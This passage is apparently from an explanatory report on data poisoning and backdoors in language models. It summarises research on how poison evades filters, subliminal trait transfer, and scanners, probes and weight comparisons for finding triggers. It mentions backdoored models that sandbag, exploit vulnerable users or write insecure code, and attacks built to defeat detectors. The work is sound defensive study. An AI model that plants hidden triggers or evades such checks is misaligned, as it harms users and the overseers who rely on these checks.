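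The strongest evidence would come from training otherwise identical models with and without the suspect text. Waight and colleagues did something close to this by also training Llama 2 on unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, and on random Chinese web text. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect, so neither the language nor the subject matter can fully explain their influence. An experiment like this can show that certain text produces a bias, but to show that it did so in a particular product, an investigator would also need to know that the developer had trained on it.

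To establish intent, an investigator needs evidence about the documents and the people who wrote them, which none of these comparisons provides. Hundreds of articles making the same false claim, published in one week under invented names, would suggest an attack, while a single hospital export with two codes swapped would suggest a mistake. Even clear evidence that someone meant to persuade readers may not show that they meant to influence a model. The Chinese government meant its scripted articles to persuade readers, but Waight and colleagues believe that the articles' influence on language models has so far been unintentional.

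## Can poisoned data be found before training?

Developers can catch some poisoned data before training, mostly poison that looks odd or resembles a known attack. Even an excellent filter might discard about a thousand clean documents for each poisoned one. Developers can accept that loss to protect a model, but they can't use the filter's flags as evidence against anyone. Poison that reads like ordinary text is much harder to catch. In a 2026 experiment, an attack still worked after another model had rewritten every answer in the dataset.

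### What each check assumes

A provenance record shows where an item came from and who changed it. Developers can use it to drop everything from a source they no longer trust, without reading the documents. This works only if the poison came from a suspicious source, so it would miss a poisoned comment that a stranger left on a respected news site. A file hash would expose an image that an attacker swapped in later, but not poison that was already in a page when the maintainer hashed it.

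Deduplication removes repeated text, so it helps only if the attacker reuses the same text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoned web comments and found that a deduplication step made no difference to how many survived. The step compared whole documents, so the same comment under two different articles would probably not count as a duplicate.

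Content filters rely on poisoned examples looking like bad text. Some apply simple rules about length or repetition, some score the quality of the writing, and some use a language model to flag examples that seem harmful.

Outlier detection looks at how a model represents each example internally. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed the best-known version, spectral signatures, in 2018 for image classifiers. It gives each example x a score:

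score(x) = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)²

Here r(x) is the list of numbers that represents example x inside the model, r̄ is the average of these lists over all examples, and v is the direction in which they vary most. If poisoned examples share a trigger, it may push them the same way along v, giving them high scores. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists this method among the defences that clean data before training, but the original version needs a model trained on the suspect data. Training such a model is affordable for a small fine-tuning dataset but very expensive for pretraining. The method also assumes that the poison accounts for much of the variation. If one document in a million is poisoned, ordinary differences, such as those between recipes and court rulings,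 will determine v instead.

Influence estimates ask how much training on an example would change a particular behaviour. A simple version compares two gradients, which describe how the weights would have to change to fit the example x and to fit the behaviour b:

influence of x on b ≈ η × ∇L(x) · ∇L(b)

L is the model's error and η is the learning rate. The result approximates how much one training step on x would reduce the error on b, so a large positive value means that training on x helps the model learn b. An investigator who has already seen the harm can choose b to match it, but a developer checking data before training doesn't know what payload to look for.

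*TraceGuard* (2026) tries to overcome this for collections of captioned images by looking for patterns that poisoned items would need to share to influence the model. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations and kept more clean data than some competing methods. However, it also removed items from collections that contained no poison, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem.

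### A filter that catches 99%

Suppose a developer has 260 billion tokens of text, as in the largest of the 250-document experiments, divided into documents of 1,000 tokens each. Of these 260 million documents, 250 are poisoned. Suppose also that a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones.

Poisoned documents caught: 0.99 × 250 ≈ 247.5

Poisoned documents missed: 0.01 × 250 = 2.5

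Clean documents discarded: 0.001 × 260 million ≈ 260,000

Share of flagged documents that are poisoned: 247.5 ÷ 260,247.5 ≈ 0.095%

This is an excellent result for protection. The developer loses only a thousandth of its clean text, and only two or three poisoned documents remain.

The same filter can't identify who poisoned the data. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged documents is poisoned, so being flagged is almost no evidence against a website's owner. Checking every flagged document by hand, at a minute each, would take over 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the poison.

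The protection depends entirely on the 99%. The table shows what happens with lower catch rates.

| Poison the filter catches | Left from 250 documents | Documents an attacker needs for 250 to get through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2–3 | 25,000 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 60% | 100 | 625 |
| 6% | 235 | 266 |

A filter that caught 60% of poisoned documents might be enough against an attacker who posted exactly 250, because it would leave 100, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker who expects a filter can post more documents, and would need few or no extra if the filter catches only a small share.

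A developer can measure a filter's catch rate only on poisoned data the developer already has. An attacker can write a different kind of poison and, as Graf and colleagues assume, test it on publicly released filtering tools before using it. The 99% catch rate therefore applies to one kind of attack and may not hold for others.

### How real filters treat poisoned comments

Graf and colleagues measured how much poison would survive if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the poison into archived copies. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones, 71.9% survived the software that extracts plain text from a page. They then applied the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset, and 5.5% of the remaining poisoned pages passed.

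The filters removed 94.5% of the poison, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with their original comments. Most of the protection came from discarding nearly all pages with comments, poisoned or not. A developer who relaxed the quality threshold to get more data would also let in more poison.

Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that poison aimed at a random page reaches the training data. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 through, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. However, their comparison with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents favours the attacker, because the comments averaged 37.5 words. The same number of comments would contain only a few per cent as much poisoned text.

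Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the poison meant to produce gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. This difference is expected, because a good rewrite keeps the meaning of a text, including the claims it makes.

Filters did even worse on the fine-tuning data in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026). The study tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example for safety and relevance. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, because the examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the subject.

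### Poison that does not contain the payload

A developer worried about a particular payload, such as a false claim about a vaccine, can search the data for it. But *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn a payload that appears nowhere in its training data.

The researchers wanted to protect dataset owners by letting them prove that someone else had trained on their data. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both random, and adds texts that contain neither. The researchers selected these texts by comparing gradients, as an influence estimate does, so that training on them would push a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret itself. An influence estimate could expose such texts, but only to someone who already knew the secret.

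They trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. They tested each model by giving it the secret prompt and counting how often the right token was among its most likely predictions. The probability of getting the largest model's result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵, which is overwhelming evidence that the poison had an effect. However, a token can be among the most likely predictions without appearing in the answer, so this test is easier to pass than one that measures attack success rate (ASR).

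The poisoned texts left out the payload, so a search for it would miss them, but they were easy to find by other means. They read like random words, and a standard quality classifier rated every one of them as low quality. The examples in the Terminator experiment also left out the payload, but they read quite normally, so a search for strange text would be less likely to find them.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

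Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a teacher to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned the student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named that animal far more often than before.

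No filter for harmful or biased content would flag a list of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example, in which a developer uses a politically biased model to write code for training its successor, and the successor inherits the bias.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student model trained to reproduce those numbers learns a similar shift, and if the student is a copy of the same model, that shift makes it love owls too. Another model represents concepts differently, so the numbers usually don't have the same effect on it.

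Sometimes much of the signal lies in how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared with the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in three versions of a small Pythia model, but only 5–36% in larger OLMo models. A developer could look for unusual frequencies, but would need clean output from the same teacher for comparison.

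### Is subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small adapter. The adapter's size depends on a setting called the rank. In one test, a model named wolves in 8.9% of answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it named them in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

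The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. A student model fine-tuned with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT named wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to pass on behaviour.

Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights of three models. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) transferred a trait while training all the weights, using a method designed to strengthen the signal. Tang and colleagues then did so with ordinary subliminal learning in a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA is not strictly necessary.

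Transfer also occurred between different models, though it was much weaker. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of the trained students favoured the animal more than any control student did, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When they had different designs, only 14% did, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. The control students matter because, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found, even fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no preference can shift a model's preferences.

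The LoRA paper's results make it seem much less likely that hidden traits spread widely by accident through lists of numbers. They are less reassuring for customers of fine-tuning services, many of which use LoRA. The dependence on the system prompt is also only partly reassuring. A model that names wolves 97.9% of the time under one system prompt and 0.9% under another behaves much as if it had a backdoor, and a tester who used the wrong prompt would miss the preference.

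### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to ordinary text and got it to work between unrelated models. They told a teacher model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday requests briefly. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that another model flagged as favourable to it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

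The researchers fine-tuned four models on these datasets and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite leader, country and so on. Even after they removed a random tenth of the data, GPT-4.1 Mini, trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3, named the target in 36–78% of its answers, while models trained on clean data almost never named it.

The attack survived all 11 defences tested, one of which, random removal, was only a control. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.1 Mini.

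| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Language-model judge told how the attack works | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison itself | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, even though it was given the target and the method. Against an older attack with an obvious trigger, a judge without that information flagged every poisoned example. The catch rate of this kind of filter depends heavily on the attack, so the worked example's 99% may not hold for other attacks.

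Paraphrasing cut the success rate by more than half for three of the four targets in GPT-4.1 Mini, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they call the reductions marginal. The apparent rise for the United Kingdom may be chance, as there were only 50 questions. Still, paraphrasing does not solve the problem, because it can leave the bias in a quarter of answers.

They don't know what carries the signal. They suspect that models learn similar associations from the web, so that all of them connect the same small choices of wording with the target. Some of the few answers that the judge flagged in the United Kingdom dataset used British words for household items. Shared associations would explain why the attack works between different models, and why open-ended requests, which leave more room for choices of wording, made stronger poison.

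The attack's main limitation is that it seems to need a large share of the training data to be poisoned. In most of the experiments every example was poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A few hundred in a large dataset would probably do little. The payload was only a stated preference, and the researchers did not test whether the method could teach behavior such as writing insecure code. They trained their open-weight models with LoRA, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on those models without LoRA.

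However, a company that fine-tunes a model entirely on another model's output would meet the first condition. In that case, knowing which model wrote the text and who gave that model its instructions would help more than reading the text.

Egan and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to run trial fine-tuning and examine how the weights change. The developer fine-tunes copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher, covering different tasks. The skills required vary from task to task, but a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. The method estimates the direction of the trait, û, from the average change in the weights, Δ̄, and the matrix S, which records how the changes vary between datasets:

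û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the parts that vary and leaves the consistent part. The developer then exaggerates that part and reads the model's output. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, this revealed the teacher's preferred animal without being given a trait to look for. The method requires several datasets from one teacher and a separate training run for each. It also returns a direction when there is no trait to find, so a person still has to judge whether the exaggerated behaviour reflects a real trait.

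## Can a backdoor be found in a finished model?

An examiner who has a model's weights can often find a simple backdoor, where a fixed phrase produces a fixed response. In one 2026 test, a scanner from Microsoft found 36 of 41 such backdoors without any information about the trigger. Backdoors with vague triggers or varied responses are much harder to find, and someone who can only send prompts and read the answers has little chance of finding a backdoor without guessing its trigger. No method can yet show that a model has no backdoor.

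### Why ordinary testing fails

Suppose a trigger turns up by chance in one prompt per million, so p = 0.000001. The probability that n random prompts all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, that probability must fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p = 3 million prompts

If a trigger appears in about one in a million prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of including it. A service that answers a million prompts a day would receive it about once a day, so users would probably come across it before the testers did.

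The tester also has to see the payload and recognise it. If the model produces the payload on only half of triggered attempts, as Hu and colleagues' largest agent did, the tester needs about 6 million prompts. If the payload is a subtle flaw in a program, someone has to check every answer for flaws. The calculation also assumes that test prompts resemble real ones. This assumption fails if the trigger is a file path found only at one company.

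Examiners can do better than random testing, but how much better depends on what they have.

| What the examiner has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Sending prompts and reading the answers |
| The weights | Extracting memorised text, measuring internal activity, and testing candidate triggers in bulk |
| The weights and a clean related model | Measuring how the suspect model differs from a normal one |
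| The training data | Searching for poisoned examples, and checking whether a suspected trigger appears in them |

An examiner who can see only a suspect model's outputs can have a second language model question it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which some tampered models reported the tampering when asked the right questions. But a customer who uses a commercial model over the internet can't apply methods that need its weights, and has to rely on the developer to do so.

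### Making a model leak its poison

Language models memorise some of their training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. Their scanner therefore searches for the trigger in a small number of text fragments that the model produces on its own, rather than in every possible phrase.

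The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this under 510 settings for how the model chooses its next word. Many of the outputs closely resemble fine-tuning examples, often including the trigger and payload.

It then looks for recurring text. It groups outputs that share strings of four to six characters, keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping strings into longer fragments. The fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

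There the scanner cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary questions. It gives each one a score, averaged over the questions:

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. In a backdoored model, this is unusually low for the real trigger because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the next words are. It falls when a trigger forces one particular response. The scanner adjusts H so that empty or endlessly repeating answers don't score well. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, which falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. The scanner keeps the ten candidates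 with the lowest scores.

Finally, the scanner tries those ten on 24 other questions. A trigger with a fixed response makes the answers to different questions nearly identical, so the scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the answers' similarity score by more than 0.5.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It flagged 36 of them (88%) and none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, either the fragments did not contain the trigger or the trigger did not reach the top ten.

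All 41 models had essentially the same backdoor, in which the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat one hostile sentence. The result is good evidence that the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods, but little evidence about other backdoors. The scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms on a registry with a million models.

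A second test used the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner flagged five of six models. In one of the five, it reconstructed a phrase that did not resemble the trigger but still set off the payload. For this test, the researchers replaced the similarity score with a count of vulnerabilities and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the number of vulnerabilities. An examiner would therefore need to suspect insecure code in advance or run a separate check for each kind of payload.

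Backdoors often respond to approximate triggers, which helps the examiner. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, so reconstructing part of the trigger can be enough. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers. Clean pretraining alone had a similar effect on one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors.

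Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The method also assumes the attacker planted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose in the pretraining data, and a model trained on such prose might not reproduce it when given the start of a conversation.

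A trigger with no fixed wording is even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 short texts freely, only one related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and would not itself have activated the backdoor. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, with different settings, so it doesn't prove that the full scanner would fail. But the second step looks for a recurring phrase, and this trigger has none.

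### Trying candidate triggers

Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen in July 2026 to test whether an examiner can recover a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights. The examiner has some knowledge of what bad behavior to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their triggers range from a single token to a writing style or the mention of a particular person.

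The simplest method they tried was token look-up. They took about 24,000 random tokens from a model's vocabulary, added each to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

However, Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list themselves, so the test shows how well the ranking picks out a trigger that is already on the list, but not how likely a search is to put it there. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a particular one-token trigger only about 19% of the time. An examiner could test the whole vocabulary with about 19 million answers, which would take a lot of computation but is possible. Testing every two-token trigger would take about 2.5 trillion answers.

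Even a trigger on the list did not always stand out. According to the abstract, look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but in one 7-billion-parameter model the trigger for misclassifying harmful messages ranked only 23rd. In a 4-billion-parameter model with the same kind of backdoor, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful messages as safe. That model might just be badly trained, but Hughes and colleagues reasonably point out that a model so easy to mislead is suspicious in itself, and an examiner could reject it without knowing the trigger.

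They also tried gradient search, which starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient to choose swaps that should make the feared behaviour more likely. This never recovered a planted trigger. It found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor. According to Khilar, gradient methods in the earlier Trojan Detection Challenge recovered triggers with a recall of about 0.16, roughly as well as a baseline that sampled random sentences.

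To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues compared their effects inside the model. They measured the coupling between the input and the weights that produce a behaviour such as refusal, meaning how much a small change in the input alters those weights' influence. They then calculated a ratio for each candidate:

ρ = coupling with the candidate in the prompt ÷ coupling without it

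Planted triggers usually had a ratio below 0.80, while most jailbreaks had a higher one. This difference could be used to shorten a long list of suspicious strings. But the paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 in its methods and 0.80 in its results, so the idea needs testing on new models with a cutoff fixed in advance.

Some backdoors were easier to find because the model also responded to triggers it had not been trained to respond to. Researchers trained one model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, and it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97% of tests. An examiner who mentioned any prominent American politician might have noticed the backdoor. Backdoored models' scores on a test of truthfulness also differed by up to 10% from those of matching clean models, but an examiner would need one of those clean models to see the difference.

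### Probes and monitoring during use

A probe, the kind of classifier that Price and colleagues used to separate past from future events, can detect a backdoor as it activates. The examiner records the model's internal activity on two contrasting sets of prompts and finds the direction w in which they differ. For a new prompt x with internal activity h(x), the score is:

score(x) = w · h(x)

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes detected imminent misbehaviour in deliberately backdoored models with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered case scores higher than a random ordinary one. The contrasting prompts could be quite general and did not need to contain the trigger.

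The probe is less useful for inspecting a model before release, because it has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger. It is better suited to a system already in use, where users or attackers supply the triggers. Even there, false alarms could overwhelm the operator, as with data filters. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about a thousand false alarms for every real trigger. The probe might also fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker had trained to evade it.

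An agent's operator can also inspect each command before the computer runs it. This check could block the download command in Hu and colleagues' experiment, for example, even if the operator doesn't know the trigger. It would not help a hospital whose triage model gives a wrong ranking, because a wrong ranking looks like any other output. It would also miss a harmful command that closely resembles the agent's normal work.

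### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. It approximates the activity x as a sum:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each h is the strength of that feature (usually zero), and b is a constant. Researchers hope individual features will correspond to things a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic.

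Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, applied the method to two models, of 1 and 8 billion parameters, whose developers had deliberately planted harmless backdoors. A Latin-sounding phrase makes the models continue an English text in French or German. The researchers looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or on plain requests for a translation. In the larger model, the best feature separated the two groups perfectly when the autoencoder's own training data contained the trigger in about 1% of examples. When the share was about 0.02%, the best feature was still very good, with an F1 score of 0.946, but the median across training runs for the French trigger was only 0.324. (F1 combines the share of triggers found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

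A feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control what the model does next. Many features were active on nearly every triggered prompt, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing to French. Features in the residual stream, the running total of information that passes from layer to layer, had more effect. Switching off a selected group of them reduced the rate of French output by up to 79 percentage points.

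Antoun and colleagues already knew the trigger and used it to choose the features. An auditor would have to search thousands of features without knowing the trigger. Khilar cites an earlier attempt to find triggers with sparse autoencoders, which succeeded on toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones. For now, the method is better suited to studying a known backdoor than to finding an unknown one.

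### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

A clean reference model gives the examiner a picture of normal behaviour. Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose, starts with a public model that the examiner trusts. The examiner fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden one. The examiner then gives both models a wider set of prompts and measures how far apart they are:

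s(x) = sum over all layers of ‖h_ref(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

h_ref and h_suspect are the two models' internal activity at each layer. A large gap on a prompt suggests that the suspect model is doing something the reference model never learned. The gap also tends to be large for prompts similar in meaning to the trigger, so the examiner doesn't have to find the exact trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried the method on 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the payload. In a model trained to exploit emotionally vulnerable users, the highest-ranked groups were about bereavement and illness. In a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions on purpose, those questions ranked far above other prompts. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which the researchers had not altered,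 the top group was about politically sensitive topics in China. The researchers caution that this comparison can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour.

The method is much weaker against a meaningless trigger, such as a random string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it. It also depends on the reference model. Trigger prompts scored about 7 to 10 standard deviations above normal when the reference came from the same family as the suspect model, but about 3 to 4 when it came from a different family. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers had also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some.

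The method produces a ranking even for a clean model, so a person has to decide whether the prompts at the top reveal a hidden behaviour or just an ordinary difference between two models. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an attacker can't evade the method without damaging the backdoor, but they tested this only on the Harry Potter model. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, but the Harry Potter group had fallen to 31st place, so an examiner who read only the top ten would have missed it.

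In November 2026, Khilar claimed that an examiner can read a trigger directly from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted reference from those of the suspect to obtain the change, ΔW. For every token k in the vocabulary, it then calculates how strongly that change acts on the token:

r(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

x(k) is the token's representation inside the base model, which the examiner trusts and can safely run. The average covers a selection of weight matrices in the early layers. If fine-tuning has taught the model to watch for a particular token, r(k) should be large for that token.

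The raw values are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model strengthens many of the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

z(k) = (r(k) − μ(k)) ÷ s(k)

μ(k) and s(k) are the token's average and standard deviation across comparisons between clean fine-tuned models. For the backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger", the highest-scoring candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then applied it to new triggers. It named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

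That is a strong result for a very specific situation. The models had at most half a billion parameters, the task was artificial, and one training example in eight contained the trigger. The examiner also needs the exact base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. Khilar also reports that another weights-only detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (0.5 is guessing). Khilar built an attack showing that someone who knows the formula can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor.

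A trigger recovered this way also needs testing before it counts as proof of a working backdoor. In one case, the method correctly recovered the trigger of a backdoor that later training had already destroyed. An examiner with the training data could search it for the trigger phrase and see what followed.

### Backdoors that no one can detect

Some backdoors may be impossible to find by any practical inspection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain simple two-layer neural networks. According to Khilar's summary, no efficient procedure can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the weights, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

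Like much of modern cryptography, the argument depends on certain problems being hard to solve. The attacker chooses a secret direction and builds a faint pattern along it into numbers that would normally be random. Anyone who knows the secret can use the pattern to change the network's answer. To everyone else the numbers look like ordinary noise, and a method that could reliably distinguish them from noise would also solve one of the hard problems. The guarantee would no longer hold if someone found an efficient solution to that problem.

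Khilar cites two later proofs that extend the idea. One covers trained image models, and the other covers a class of deeper networks and holds even against an examiner with unlimited computing power. None of the proofs Khilar describes covers a large language model trained in the usual way, but they make it seem unlikely that anyone will build a scanner that finds every backdoor in every kind of network.

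These proofs also assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Someone who plants documents on the web has much less control, because the model must learn the backdoor from examples. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that poisoned data can't teach a model a cryptographic backdoor, because the model would have to recognise a secret that is practically impossible to learn from examples. By the same reasoning, an examiner with the weights should be able to reconstruct a backdoor that the model can learn from examples.

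If Kaneko is right, backdoors from poisoned data are in principle easier to find than those an attacker builds by hand. But the argument does not provide a method that works on a commercial model. The examiner also may not know which kind of attacker to expect, so a company that downloads a model from a stranger has to consider both.

The proofs concern inspection of the finished weights, so people could still notice harm after the trigger appears. A developer who controls the whole training process, including its random numbers, is also in a better position than an examiner who receives only the finished model.

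### What a clean result means

An auditor who finds no payload can still put an upper limit on how often one appears. If n random prompts produce no payload, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 ÷ n of such prompts would produce one. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is about 3 in 10,000, so a service that receives a million similar prompts a day could still produce the payload up to about 300 times a day. The limit applies only to prompts like those tested and to payloads the auditor would have recognised.

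The value of a clean scan is harder to quantify because it depends on which backdoors attackers use. Suppose that 1% of the models from some source have a backdoor, and that a scanner finds 88% of backdoors with no false alarms. After a clean scan, the probability that a model has a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.12%. If only half of the backdoors are of a type the scanner can find, and it finds 88% of those, the probability falls to about 0.56%. If attackers have switched to types it can't find, the probability stays at 1%. Nobody knows the real proportions, so any single probability an auditor quotes depends mostly on an assumption about them.

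An honest report of a scan would therefore include the method, the type of backdoor it can detect, the prompts or candidates it covered, and the exact version of the weights. The result would not apply to a version that a customer later fine-tunes or compresses, and it would not rule out a bias that needs no trigger. For the hospital in the invented triage case, a clean scan in January 2027 would be evidence that the developer had checked for known kinds of backdoor before release, but it would not justify a promise that the model would still rank patients correctly in 2029.

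## Can a backdoor be removed, and can the harm be traced to its source?

Developers can often suppress a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In several 2026 experiments, removal methods cut the attack success rate (ASR) from well above 50% to below 10%, usually with little loss of ordinary ability. Showing that a backdoor is gone is harder, because a model may still recognise a trigger after it stops producing the payload. Tracing harm to particular training data is harder still and may be impossible if nobody kept the right records.

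### Going back or starting again

The simplest remedy is to return to an earlier version of the model. But the developer has to know when the poison entered, and loses everything the model learned since then. Even an earlier version that behaves well may contain the backdoor. In two of Hu and colleagues' three largest agents, for example, going back to the base model and repeating the clean fine-tuning would make the backdoor reappear.

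Retraining without the suspect data should remove a backdoor if the developer finds nearly all of the poison, since clean text rarely contains the trigger. A false belief may be harder to remove. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that linked the two halves of each tested fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. The first model answered about 660 of the facts correctly, and the second still got about 60% of those right, presumably because it could guess many answers from related text.

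### Repairing the weights

The other remedies change the finished model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests. The triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The first four rows of the table give the results for these triggers in that order. The last two rows come from separate tests in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) and *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026).

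| Remedy | What the developer must know | ASR before and after | Cost to ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on refusals | The attack's goal | 84% → 58%; 93% → 88%; 78% → 24% | None measured |
| Latent adversarial training (BEEAR) | The likely payload | 84% → 8%; 93% → 59%; 78% → 16% | Score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10 in the first case, and by about 0.5 in the others |
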